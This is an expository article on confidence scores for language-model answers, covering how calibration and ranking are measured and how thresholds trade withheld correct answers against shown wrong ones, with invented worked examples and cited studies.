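# Confidence scores in language models: calibration, thresholds and discarded correct answers

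## What a confidence score is and how its calibration is measured

A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely an answer or statement is to be correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply one for nearly anything they write. Software built around the models then shows the answers with high scores, drops or re-checks those with low ones, or gives a confident answer more weight when several answers disagree.

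Confidence scores were in use before chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the network that detects pedestrians has low confidence. Such a network picks from a fixed list of labels, so the obvious confidence score is the probability it assigns to the label it picked. A language model writes free text, and at least four different numbers could serve as its confidence score.

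### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model writes "It is Canberra." (The figures below are invented, but researchers use all four calculations.)

Start with the string probability, the probability of producing exactly this wording after this question. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole string:

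$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here q is the question and the w's are the tokens of the answer. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.20 to "It", 0.90 to "is", 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.95 to the full stop, the string probability is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.137. Most of the reduction comes from "It", a choice of wording that doesn't affect which city the answer names. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. A common correction, given in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. For the Canberra answer, that is the fourth root of 0.137, or 0.61. The correction makes long and short answers easier to compare, but 0.61 is no longer the probability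 of any particular event.

One could also add up the string probabilities of every wording that means the same thing. If "Canberra." has probability 0.40 and "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 0.28, the three wordings total about 0.82. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a complex claim has too many possible paraphrases to list. Some wordings also don't clearly belong to one answer. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which outcome of a coin toss the string "probably heads" should count towards.

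Sampling frequency avoids the listing problem. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times, letting it choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counts how often the same answer comes back. If eight runs out of ten name Canberra, the sampling frequency is 0.80. The experimenter also needs a way to decide which answers count as the same. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a language model as the judge and leaves refusals out of the count. Ten runs give a rather coarse score, since it can only be a multiple of 0.1. If the underlying share is 0.80, chance alone also produces a standard deviation of about 0.13. The score depends on the temperature too, a setting that controls how strongly the random choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token,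 so every run should give the same answer and the frequency should be 1 whatever the question.

To measure P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in the Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), show the model the original question with a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "True" option as its next token. Suppose that for the answer "It is Canberra", the model gives 0.90 to "True", 0.06 to "False" and 0.04 to other tokens. Matta and colleagues divide the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False", which gives 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.94. The philosophy paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that they divide because a model may give some of its probability to replies that avoid the question, which are evidence of neither assent nor dissent. *When Calibration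 Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of "True" without dividing, so the score in this example would be 0.90.

The last kind of score is stated confidence, which is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* prompts the model for a number from 0 to 100 and divides it by 100, so a reply of "95" becomes 0.95. Models can also express confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) lets models choose from a list of phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converts each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people.

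The same answer therefore has a string probability of 0.14, a sampling frequency of 0.80, a P(True) of 0.94 and a stated confidence of 0.95. The choice of score often depends on what the system can access. String probability and P(True) require the model's token probabilities, which Tian and colleagues note many commercial chat models do not provide. Stated confidence and sampling frequency require only the model's text output. A system can also estimate P(True) from text, by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting how often the model replies "true".

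### The chance of saying it and the chance of its being true

Papers on confidence scores often write P(statement | question) without saying whether they mean the probability that the model will produce the statement when given the question, or the probability that the statement is true, as far as the model can tell. Much of the trouble with confidence scores, and much of the argument about them, comes from the difference between these two quantities. Matta and colleagues give them separate symbols and call the probability of truth the model's "credence", a philosopher's word for degree of belief. They use credence as the standard for testing the scores, and add that this doesn't require assuming a model really holds coherent beliefs.

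The string probability of an answer can differ from the chance that the answer is correct, even when the model has made no mistake. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that favours heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written reports of coin tosses will write "heads" as often as people do in such reports, which could be any percentage. A model trained to make correct predictions should write "heads" every time, because that makes it right in 60% of cases, while writing "heads" in only 60% of its answers would make it right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. For this second model, the string probability of "heads" is 1, although the chance of heads is still 0.6.

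String probability can also be far lower than the chance that an answer is correct. In one of the arithmetic tasks set by Lin and colleagues, the model has to name any prime number below 208. There are 46 of them, so a model that knew them all and chose evenly would give each a probability of about 0.02, even though each is certainly correct. Sampling frequency would be similarly low, because the runs would scatter over the 46 primes, but P(True) and stated confidence can be close to 1 for each.

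In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a mathematical exposition, Aboulalaâ (2026) traces the relation between a model's probabilities and the truth to the training objective. A model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text. This objective pushes its probabilities towards the observed frequencies of the event "this token comes next", and no term in it refers to the world. High probability therefore means that a string is typical, and a typical string can be false. This seems logically right, but it does not exclude a correlation between typicality and truth, since people write that Canberra is the capital of Australia largely because it is. Anyone who reads sampling frequency as a degree of belief relies on that correlation. Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that, at the chosen temperature, the share of runs that give an answer equals the credence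 in it. They say that most work on sampling makes this assumption without mentioning it.

P(True) and stated confidence are both meant to estimate the probability of truth directly, but both do so through more text. P(True) is the probability that the model will produce the word "True" after a certain prompt, and a stated confidence of "95" is a string like any other. Wagner and Abend argue that asking for the number is nevertheless the sound method in principle, because the number then refers to the event and not to a description of it. Their argument concerns what the number means, so one still has to check against the facts whether the model writes the right number.

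### Calibration

The usual check is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions that each have confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the truth and P̂ for the confidence score, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

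Calibration is a property of a confidence score on a set of questions. A single answer cannot show calibration because it is either right or wrong.

Few answers share exactly the same score, which is why researchers sort them into bins and compare averages. Take 100 answers, of which 56 are correct, and suppose a model gives each of them a confidence of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. Three bins of equal width then look like this:

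| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated score lies on the diagonal. Here the lowest bin is above the diagonal because its answers are right more often than their scores suggest, which is called underconfidence. The highest bin is below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, and in this case half the answers are in the worst-calibrated bin.

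Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the sizes into account. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. The best possible ECE is 0. For the table above, ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.00 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12.

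Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that the ECE depends on the bins. If all 100 answers go in one bin, the mean confidence is 0.64 and the accuracy is 0.56, so the ECE falls to 0.08 because underconfidence in some answers cancels some of the overconfidence in others. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width. Matta and colleagues also square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root, which penalises large gaps more and would turn the 0.12 into 0.15. Readers therefore need to check how two papers computed their calibration errors before comparing them.

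The Brier score needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and it is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and writing 0.5 for every answer gives a score of 0.25. A correct answer at confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, while a wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81. For the 100 answers above, the total is 24.4, and about half of that comes from the 15 wrong answers at 0.9. Dividing the total by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.244, barely better than 0.25.

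An advantage of the Brier score is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the confidence score equals the true chance that the answer is correct. If that chance is q and the confidence score is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, but the second is zero only if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a perfectly calibrated score does not in general get a Brier score of zero. In the example, miscalibration contributes 0.022 of the 0.244, and the remaining 0.222 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence.

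### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. Geng and colleagues distinguish relative confidence, where only the order of the scores matters, from absolute confidence, where 70% of the answers scored 0.7 must be correct.

The standard measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one lowers a cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom and plots the share of correct answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area underneath has a simpler interpretation. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranker gets 1. In the example there are 56 × 44 = 2,464 such pairs.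 The correct answer wins 1,225 of them and ties in 834, so the AUROC is (1,225 + 417) / 2,464 = 0.67. (Tian and colleagues report something they label AUC, which is a different quantity: the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.)

A score can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If each of the 100 answers is given the same confidence, 0.56, which is their average accuracy, the single occupied bin has a gap of zero and the ECE is 0, but the score can't be used to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, describe a constant score like this as "mostly useless", and Matta and colleagues make the same objection to judging scores by calibration alone. The calibration is also fragile, because it can depend on errors that cancel across topics. If half the questions are about history, with 40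 of 50 correct, and half are about chemistry, with 16 of 50 correct, then 0.56 is too low by 0.24 for history and too high by 0.24 for chemistry.

If every correct answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, calibration is very poor, because the wrong answers are scored as near certain. A cut-off at 0.985 still separates the two groups perfectly. The table compares these scores with the original ones, using the same 100 answers and three bins.

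| Confidence given to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, as above | 0.12 | 0.244 | 0.67 |
| The same answers, relabelled 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| 0.56 for every answer | 0 | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.98 if wrong | 0.43 | 0.423 | 1 |

The perfect ranker has by far the worst Brier score, because the score also depends on calibration. The Brier score therefore can't replace separate measures of ranking and calibration.

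The relabelled row shows the effect of recalibration, which replaces each confidence level with the fraction of answers at that level that were correct in an already marked set. This corrects the ECE, at least as long as new questions resemble the marked ones, and leaves the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged. Recalibration would make the 0.99-and-0.98 score flawless. The constant score would stay at 0.56 because it does not rank the answers.

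The order of the confidence scores also limits how well a threshold, the score below which a system drops an answer, can separate correct answers from wrong ones. When AUROC is below 1, at least one wrong answer scores at least as high as some correct answer. Any threshold must then keep that wrong answer or drop the correct one (a false discard), and recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot change this.

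## A worked example: what a threshold keeps and what it discards

Take an invented example in which a model answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. Someone then marks all the answers, with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 330 |

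The score is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC of 0.74 is fairly good but far from perfect.

A system that drops every answer scored below 0.8 shows users only the top group, which has 270 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. This lowers the error rate from 33% to 10%, but the system also drops 400 of the 670 correct answers. These false discards make up 57% of the 700 dropped answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would show 550 correct answers and 150 wrong ones. It would discard only 120 correct answers, but its error rate would be 21%.

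Whether a threshold of 0.8 is too strict depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, so the 57% alone does not prove that it is.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. Giving it beats abstaining when

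$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This break-even point equals a chosen threshold t when the penalty is λ = t/(1 − t). Thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The next table shows how the 1,000 answers score at two of these penalties.

| Threshold | Correct kept | Wrong kept | Correct discarded | Score at penalty 4 | Score at penalty 1 |
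|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 330 | 0 | −650 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 150 | 120 | −50 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 270 | 30 | 400 | 150 | 240 |

Each threshold scores the highest of the three options at the penalty it was set for. The two thresholds differ only in whether they keep the 400 answers at 0.7 confidence. Keeping them earns 280 points and loses 480 at a penalty of 4, but earns 280 and loses only 120 at a penalty of 1.

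False discards therefore have to be weighed against the errors that the threshold prevents. At 0.8 the system loses 400 points by discarding correct answers, but it would have lost 1,200 points by keeping the 300 wrong answers it also discarded. When a score is calibrated, the fraction of correct answers in every group below a threshold t is less than t, so nearly 80% of the answers discarded at 0.8 could be correct even if the threshold is set properly. If more than 80% of the discarded answers were correct, or more than 80% of some subset identifiable in advance, that would be a sign of a fault.

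Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, trace the idea of abstaining at low confidence to C. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Abstention by a classifier is still called the "reject option". Plaut and colleagues score language models as described above, with penalties of 1 and 2 for wrong answers, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.67. Benchmarks that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic.

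Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, derive an equivalent rule from costs. They assume that a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks every answer the system does not accept. If a review costs c and accepting a wrong answer costs 1, the system should accept an answer when its confidence is at least 1 − c. A review cost of 0.2 again gives a threshold of 0.8. Correct answers below the threshold still reach the user after review, so a false discard takes up the reviewer's time but does not lose the answer.

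### When the scores are wrong

The rule depends on the confidence scores being calibrated. If the model is underconfident about its best answers and gives the top group 0.75 rather than 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 discards all 1,000 answers, including the 670 correct ones, and the total score at a penalty of 4 falls from 150 to 0. If the model instead gives the top group 0.9 but gives the middle group 0.85 rather than 0.7, the same threshold keeps 700 answers, of which 150 are wrong, and the total score is −50.

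In both cases the three groups are still in the right order and the AUROC is still 0.74. The expected calibration error is 0.045 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, which many readers would take for good calibration. Because this error is an average over all the answers, readers can't tell from it how many answers lie close to the threshold.

Dey and colleagues found an extreme case of this with a Qwen model (one of Alibaba's open models) on mathematics problems. Their review cost was 0.1, which put the threshold at 0.9. When they adapted the score recalibration to harder problems, the highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers the system accepted fell from 73.0% to zero. The recalibration had evidently given almost three-quarters of the answers nearly the same score, so they all fell below the threshold together.

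One common way to recalibrate is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues studied in their 2017 paper on calibration. A model computes a raw score for each option, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number T before this step. It is the same operation as the temperature setting in sampling, but here one picks the T that makes the confidence scores fit a set of marked answers. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which corrects overconfidence. With only two options, such as "True" and "False", the effect on a probability p is

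$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

If the model is overconfident, it might report 0.988, 0.845 and 0.308 for the three groups. Applying T = 2 changes these to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which restores calibration. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 700 answers before the correction and 300 after it. The correction raises false discards from 120 to 400, but with a penalty of 4 it also raises the total score from −50 to 150. Applying T = 2 to scores that were already calibrated would do harm, because it would lower 0.9 to 0.75 and the threshold would then discard every answer.

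Temperature scaling changes which answers fall below a fixed threshold but, like other order-preserving recalibration, preserves their ranking by confidence. A small exception arises when a question has three or more options, because the top option's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the others. For example, suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now ranks above the first.

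Recalibration also can't recover information that the score never contained. In an example by Dey and colleagues, a model gives every answer the same confidence score, even though all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours and anyone who looked at the questions could predict them. If the 120 wrong answers at 0.7 in the 1,000-answer example were all of this kind, a score that took question type into account could let the system keep the other 280. It would then show 550 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and with a penalty of 4 per wrong answer, its total would be 430 instead of 150.

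Such gains are harder to get in practice. Dey and colleagues trained predictors on the internal activations and answer probabilities of four small models. On yes-or-no questions, these predictors had Brier scores 0.012 to 0.017 lower than the best order-preserving recalibration the researchers could derive from them. On a set of science questions, however, one model's predictor led to worse decisions about what to review than a simpler score did, at every review cost they tried. The Brier score is an average over all answers, so lowering it improves decisions only if correct answers move above the threshold or incorrect ones move below it.

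### Error against coverage

Each threshold determines the coverage (the share of questions that still get an answer) and the error rate among those answers. Plotting error rate against coverage for every threshold gives an error-coverage curve, which many papers call a risk-coverage curve. In the example, the error rate is 10% at 30% coverage, 21% at 70% and 33% at 100%. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for all the miscalibrated versions above. A score that ranks answers better has a lower curve.

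The curve doesn't show false discards, but they are easy to work out from it. If A is the accuracy over all questions, κ the coverage and r the error rate among the answers given, then

$$\text{correct answers discarded, as a share of all questions}=A-\kappa(1-r)$$

At a threshold of 0.8 this is 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.40, which matches the 400 false discards counted earlier.

Choosing a point on the curve requires either a weight for errors or a target. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) use a simple rule to set the threshold for the confidence-based methods they compare with their own. They try every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on a set of marked answers and choose the one with the lowest total of correct answers withheld and wrong answers given. In the worked example, the totals are 400 + 30 = 430 at a threshold of 0.8, 120 + 150 = 270 at 0.5, and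 330 with no threshold, so the rule gives 0.5.

Counting the two mistakes equally is itself a judgement, equivalent to setting the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. At that penalty, the score is always 670 minus the total. Someone who considers a wrong answer four times as bad as a missing one would multiply the number of wrong answers by four before adding. The totals are then 520 at 0.8, 720 at 0.5 and 1,320 with no threshold, so 0.8 is the best of the three.

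This kind of search also works when the scores are miscalibrated, because it chooses the threshold by results and doesn't assume that a confidence score is the probability of being correct. With the top group at 0.75, it would put the threshold between 0.70 and 0.75. Plaut and colleagues took this approach because the chat models they tested were overconfident. For each model, they chose the threshold that scored best on 20 marked questions. This worked almost as well as using half of all the questions, although 10 were clearly too few. At a penalty of 2, abstention raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and that of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo from 60.0 to 65.2. At a penalty of 1, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points, because a model that is usually right makes few errors for abstention to remove, and abstaining can discard many of its correct answers.

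### Guarantees on the error rate

An operator may instead have a limit, such as "no more than 5% of the answers we show can be wrong". With a calibrated score, a threshold of 0.95 would be enough to meet this limit. Several recent methods try to provide the same assurance with uncalibrated scores.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, take a set of marked answers and count the errors among those that each possible threshold would keep. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they replace it with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. They then choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the error limit. This guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the error rate among accepted answers stays within the limit, provided future questions come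 from the same population as the marked ones.

In the 1,000-answer example, 30 of the 300 answers above 0.8 are wrong, which is 10%. One of the two bounds that Dong and Shinnou use comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With n = 300 and δ = 0.05 that adds 7 points, for a bound of 17%. Their other bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is tighter and comes to about 13%. If the limit is 15%, the system keeps 300 answers under the second bound. Under the first it finds no acceptable threshold and answers nothing. (These figures are for one threshold fixed in advance. Testing several calls for stricter bounds, and although the proof by Dong and Shinnou includes that correction, their experiments leave it out.)

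Neither bound limits false discards. A system that never answers makes no errors, so it meets every target. The method keeps as many answers as its bound permits by taking the loosest threshold that passes, but it may still discard any number of correct ones. Dong and Shinnou report the share of answers accepted, so one can estimate false discards with the formula above. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, got 27.1% of the questions wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With a limit of 5%, the system accepted 39.1% of its answers, and 4.1% of those were wrong. The discarded correct answers then come to 0.729 − 0.391 × 0.959 = 0.354 of all questions, which is nearly half of the model's correct answers and 58% of the answers discarded. With a limit of 10%, the system discards about 24% of the correct answers, and with a limit of 20%, about 3%.

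Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found that the guarantee of one earlier method, LEC, can fail. LEC also looks for the loosest threshold that passes a test on marked answers. As the threshold loosens, each added correct answer makes the test easier to pass and each added wrong one makes it harder, so a threshold can pass just because a few correct answers happened to come in a row. Wang and colleagues calculated an error rate of 20.8% for an invented population with 25 marked answers and a limit of 20%. This small excess shows that the guarantee does not hold in general.

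Their replacement starts from a cautious threshold, tested on separate marked answers, and loosens it by a limited number of answers. This can discard many correct answers. On TriviaQA, with the error rate limited to 20%, the new method kept 0.40% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. LEC had kept 34.69%, with an observed error rate of 19.89%. On CommonsenseQA, the larger Qwen2.5-32B was wrong about 16% of the time, so it met the 20% limit without any filter. The new method still dropped 22% of its answers, and by the formula more than half of those were correct. Much of this loss came from how the researchers chose the starting threshold. When they chose it for coverage rather than for its safety margin, the method kept 99.97% of the answers, with an error rate of 16.01%.

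The same statistics could also bound the share of correct answers that a system discards, since the marked set includes the answers below the threshold. The ranking would still limit how low both bounds could be at once. In the 1,000-answer example, a system with a 10% error rate discards 60% of the correct answers, while one that discards at most 20% of them has an error rate of about 21%. Conformal filtering, which removes individual claims from a long answer, offers related guarantees.

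### Ranking and calibration in more accurate models

Better ranking lets a threshold remove wrong answers while discarding fewer correct ones, so it matters whether better models rank their answers better. Plaut and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 14 chat models, using five multiple-choice datasets and two wordings of the instructions. Their confidence score was the probability a model gave to the letter it chose. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. Across models, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.83. They found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error (−0.21), and they predicted that ranking would improve with future models while calibration would not.

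The second half of that result is less certain than the first. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value between about −0.67 and 0.36, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement in calibration. The models are also old, and the test covered only questions answered with a single letter.

Later results are consistent with the finding but don't test it directly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. That is close to GPT-4 Turbo's figure in 2024, though the questions and confidence scores were different. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes current models as still poorly calibrated. It cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which further training caused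 overconfidence in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Zollo and colleagues correct calibration and ranking separately. For calibration, they ask a model each question twice, record whether the two answers agree, and fit a map from the existing confidence score to the rate of agreement. This doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. To improve the ranking, they train a new score on the model's internal activations before fitting the map. They report much lower calibration error across nine reasoning models and five sets of questions. But the method depends on agreement being a good stand-in for correctness. A model that makes the same mistake both times will get a high confidence score for it.

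## Scoring answers by the probability of their wording

A threshold on string probability can discard a correct answer simply because the answer has several wordings, which have to share its probability. Suppose someone asks a model which city is the seat of the Dutch government. That city goes by three names, and the model assigns these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Answer | String probability | Right or wrong |
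|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 0.25 | Right |
| Den Haag | 0.20 | Right |
| 's-Gravenhage | 0.15 | Right |
| Amsterdam | 0.40 | Wrong |

A system that picks the most probable string answers "Amsterdam". A system with a threshold of 0.5 gives no answer, because all four strings fall below it. But the three names for the right city have a total probability of 0.60, so that city would pass the same threshold if the system added their probabilities.

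Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so every extra wording of an answer takes probability from the others. In a multiple-choice test, this happens even if the competing wordings are not among the options. In one of their examples, the question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may assign most of the probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option, and very little to "whirlpool bath". They also report that GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

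### Dividing by a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing two probabilities of the same string:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid \text{question})}{P(y\mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

The neutral prompt is meant to elicit the same kind of answer but leaves out the question. For CommonsenseQA it is "? the answer is:", and for a test about causes it is "because". The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. The "domain" is the type of task, which the neutral prompt represents. Holtzman and colleagues use such a prompt because a model's estimates of a string's probability vary widely without any context.

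Suppose a neutral prompt for Dutch cities gives the four strings probabilities of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.50. The ratio is then 5 for each name of The Hague and 0.8 for Amsterdam, so every name for the right city scores higher than Amsterdam. The three names have the same ratio because both prompts split the city's probability among them in the same proportions, so the split cancels out. If the proportions differed, the split would cancel only in part. The ratio is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.5 has no particular meaning for it, and an operator would have to choose a threshold from marked answers.

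The ratio also removes some useful information, because it penalises any answer that is common in its domain, whatever its wording. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of the Netherlands and gives 0.90 to Amsterdam and 0.01 to Lelystad, a much smaller city. If the neutral prompt gives them 0.50 and 0.001, their ratios are 1.8 and 10, so Lelystad is ranked above the correct answer.

King and Flanigan (2023), in *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, reduce this risk with a partial correction. Their task is to turn a customer's request, such as a four-star hotel with parking, into entries that a booking program can use. The model writes its own candidate answers, and the system re-ranks the five most likely. King and Flanigan raise the denominator to a power β and report that values between 0 and 1 work better than the full ratio. They also set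 a minimum of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for the denominator, because a very small estimate for a rare entry can make the ratio extremely large. With β = 0.5, the correct answer scores highest on both Dutch questions. "The Hague" scores 1.12 and Amsterdam 0.57 on the first, and Amsterdam scores 1.27 and Lelystad 0.32 on the second.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the full ratio on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using 16 tests from 13 datasets. The ratio had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the tests, depending on the model. The table gives the largest model's accuracy on five of these tests. "Length-normalised" refers to the geometric-mean correction for length.

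| Test | String probability | Length-normalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The ratio fails in the last two rows. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases on topics such as how clouds form, and the ratio lowers their scores because they are common. HellaSwag's wrong options are machine-written continuations that fit the topic but read strangely on their own. A low probability under the neutral prompt helps identify such text, but dividing by that probability removes the signal.

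The evidence that competition between wordings held string probability back is weaker. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by swapping the two halves of each COPA question. They compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each of two causes, "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded", rather than comparing the causes as continuations of "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same string every time, so wordings can't compete. All the scoring methods gave identical results on the swapped questions, but they had to, because dividing by the same length or the same neutral probability can't change the order. Their agreement therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that competition was the main cause. If it had been, string probability should have done better after the swap. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the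 largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The swapped sentences may read less naturally, as Holtzman and colleagues suggest, which could hide a gain. The ratio clearly helped these models on most tests, but this experiment does not establish why.

### Long answers and short ones

String probability falls quickly as answers get longer. If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, an answer of six tokens scores 0.53 and one of seven scores 0.48. A threshold of 0.5 would discard every such answer of seven tokens or more, even though its tokens are as probable as those in the shorter answers.

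Averaging over tokens removes this effect but can hide a guess. Take a 20-token sentence in which 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, the year of a battle, has a probability of 0.2. The string probability is 0.17, close to that of the year itself. The geometric mean is 0.91, so the sentence passes a threshold of 0.9 because its other words are predictable. The year alone would score 0.2 by either method.

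Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalisation as an assumption that long and short answers are equally uncertain on average. The assumption is sometimes roughly true. In their experiments, normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test with answers of varying length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all the reference answers are a word or a short phrase.

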